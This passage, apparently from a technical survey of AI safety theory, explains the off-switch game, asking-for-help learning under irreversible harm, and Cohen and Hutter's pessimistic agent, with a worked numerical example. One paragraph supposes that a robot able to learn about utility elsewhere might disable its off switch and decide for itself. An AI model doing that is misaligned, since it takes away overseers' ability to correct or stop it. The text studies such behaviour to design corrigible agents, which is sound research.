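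If the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here π̇ is how steeply the human's probability of allowing the plan rises with U, C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and the variance σ² measures uncertainty about utility. A high σ² is a reason to wait, but it may not be enough if the human's choices hardly depend on U or if the robot has strong evidence for its own choice.

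Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when σ² matches the correct Bayesian posterior, so inflating σ² to make the robot ask more often would make it less useful. Using return variance for σ² would make the robot wait too often in noisy but familiar situations. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes the variance as uncertainty about the utility of the intended action, and notes that a robot with too much uncertainty is too inefficient to be useful.

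*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version of the game where the human first communicates a preference and the robot uses it to estimate utilities. If the human is only partly rational, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain. The original game is also limited because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about U elsewhere, it might disable the switch, gather that information and decide for itself.

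### Irreparable harm and a pessimistic agent

Most learning algorithms discover which actions are bad by trying them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that this works only if no mistake causes irreparable harm, and proposes giving the agent a mentor to ask. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm and asks for help in unfamiliar situations. If what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, the average reward it gives up per step and the fraction of steps on which it asks both go to zero. An agent that asked whenever returns were highly variable would have no such guarantee, because some environments remain noisy forever.

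Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that combines cautious action with a rule for asking for help. At each step, the agent keeps the most probable environments, adding them in order until their total probability exceeds β. It then picks the policy with the highest expected return in the worst of these environments. Because expected return averages over the chance within each environment, the agent is pessimistic about values rather than individual returns.

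With β = 0.95 and a fallback worth 4, Agent One considers both environments. Carrying on is worth 2 in the worse one, so it takes the fallback. Agent Two has only one environment, where carrying on is worth 5, so it carries on. The two agents predict the same distribution of returns but make opposite choices.

The agent decides whether to defer by drawing one possible environment and one possible mentor policy from its beliefs. It defers if the mentor would achieve more in that environment than the agent's worst-case value plus a random positive amount, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero. Suppose Agent One believes that the mentor always carries on. Values in the paper lie between 0 and 1, so we divide the returns by 10. Half the time, Agent One draws the better environment, where the mentor would achieve 0.8. Its worst-case value is 0.4, so it then defers if the random amount is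 below 0.4. If that amount is uniform between 0 and 2, this happens a fifth of the time, so Agent One defers 10 percent of the time overall. With the same mentor, both values are 0.5 for Agent Two, so it never defers.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor and its probability of deferring goes to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even one its designers didn't think of. The proof uses a possible environment that is identical to the real one until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero. Until then, no observation can distinguish the two. If β is high enough, the agent keeps this environment on its list, and any policy that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers.

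The probability that the agent ever breaks this rule is at most (1 − β) divided by the probability it initially gives that doomed environment. If that initial probability is 1 percent, β must be at least 0.9999 to guarantee a risk of at most 1 percent. The theorem assumes that the real environment is among those the agent considers and that checking for the event takes limited computation. Cohen and Hutter give no practical algorithm for complex environments.

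The agent's protection comes from epistemic uncertainty, so it doesn't cover familiar risks. Once the mentor has taken an action with a known 1 percent chance of disaster, that action is no longer unprecedented. The agent then judges it by expected reward and may repeat it, unless the rewards reflect how bad the disaster would be.
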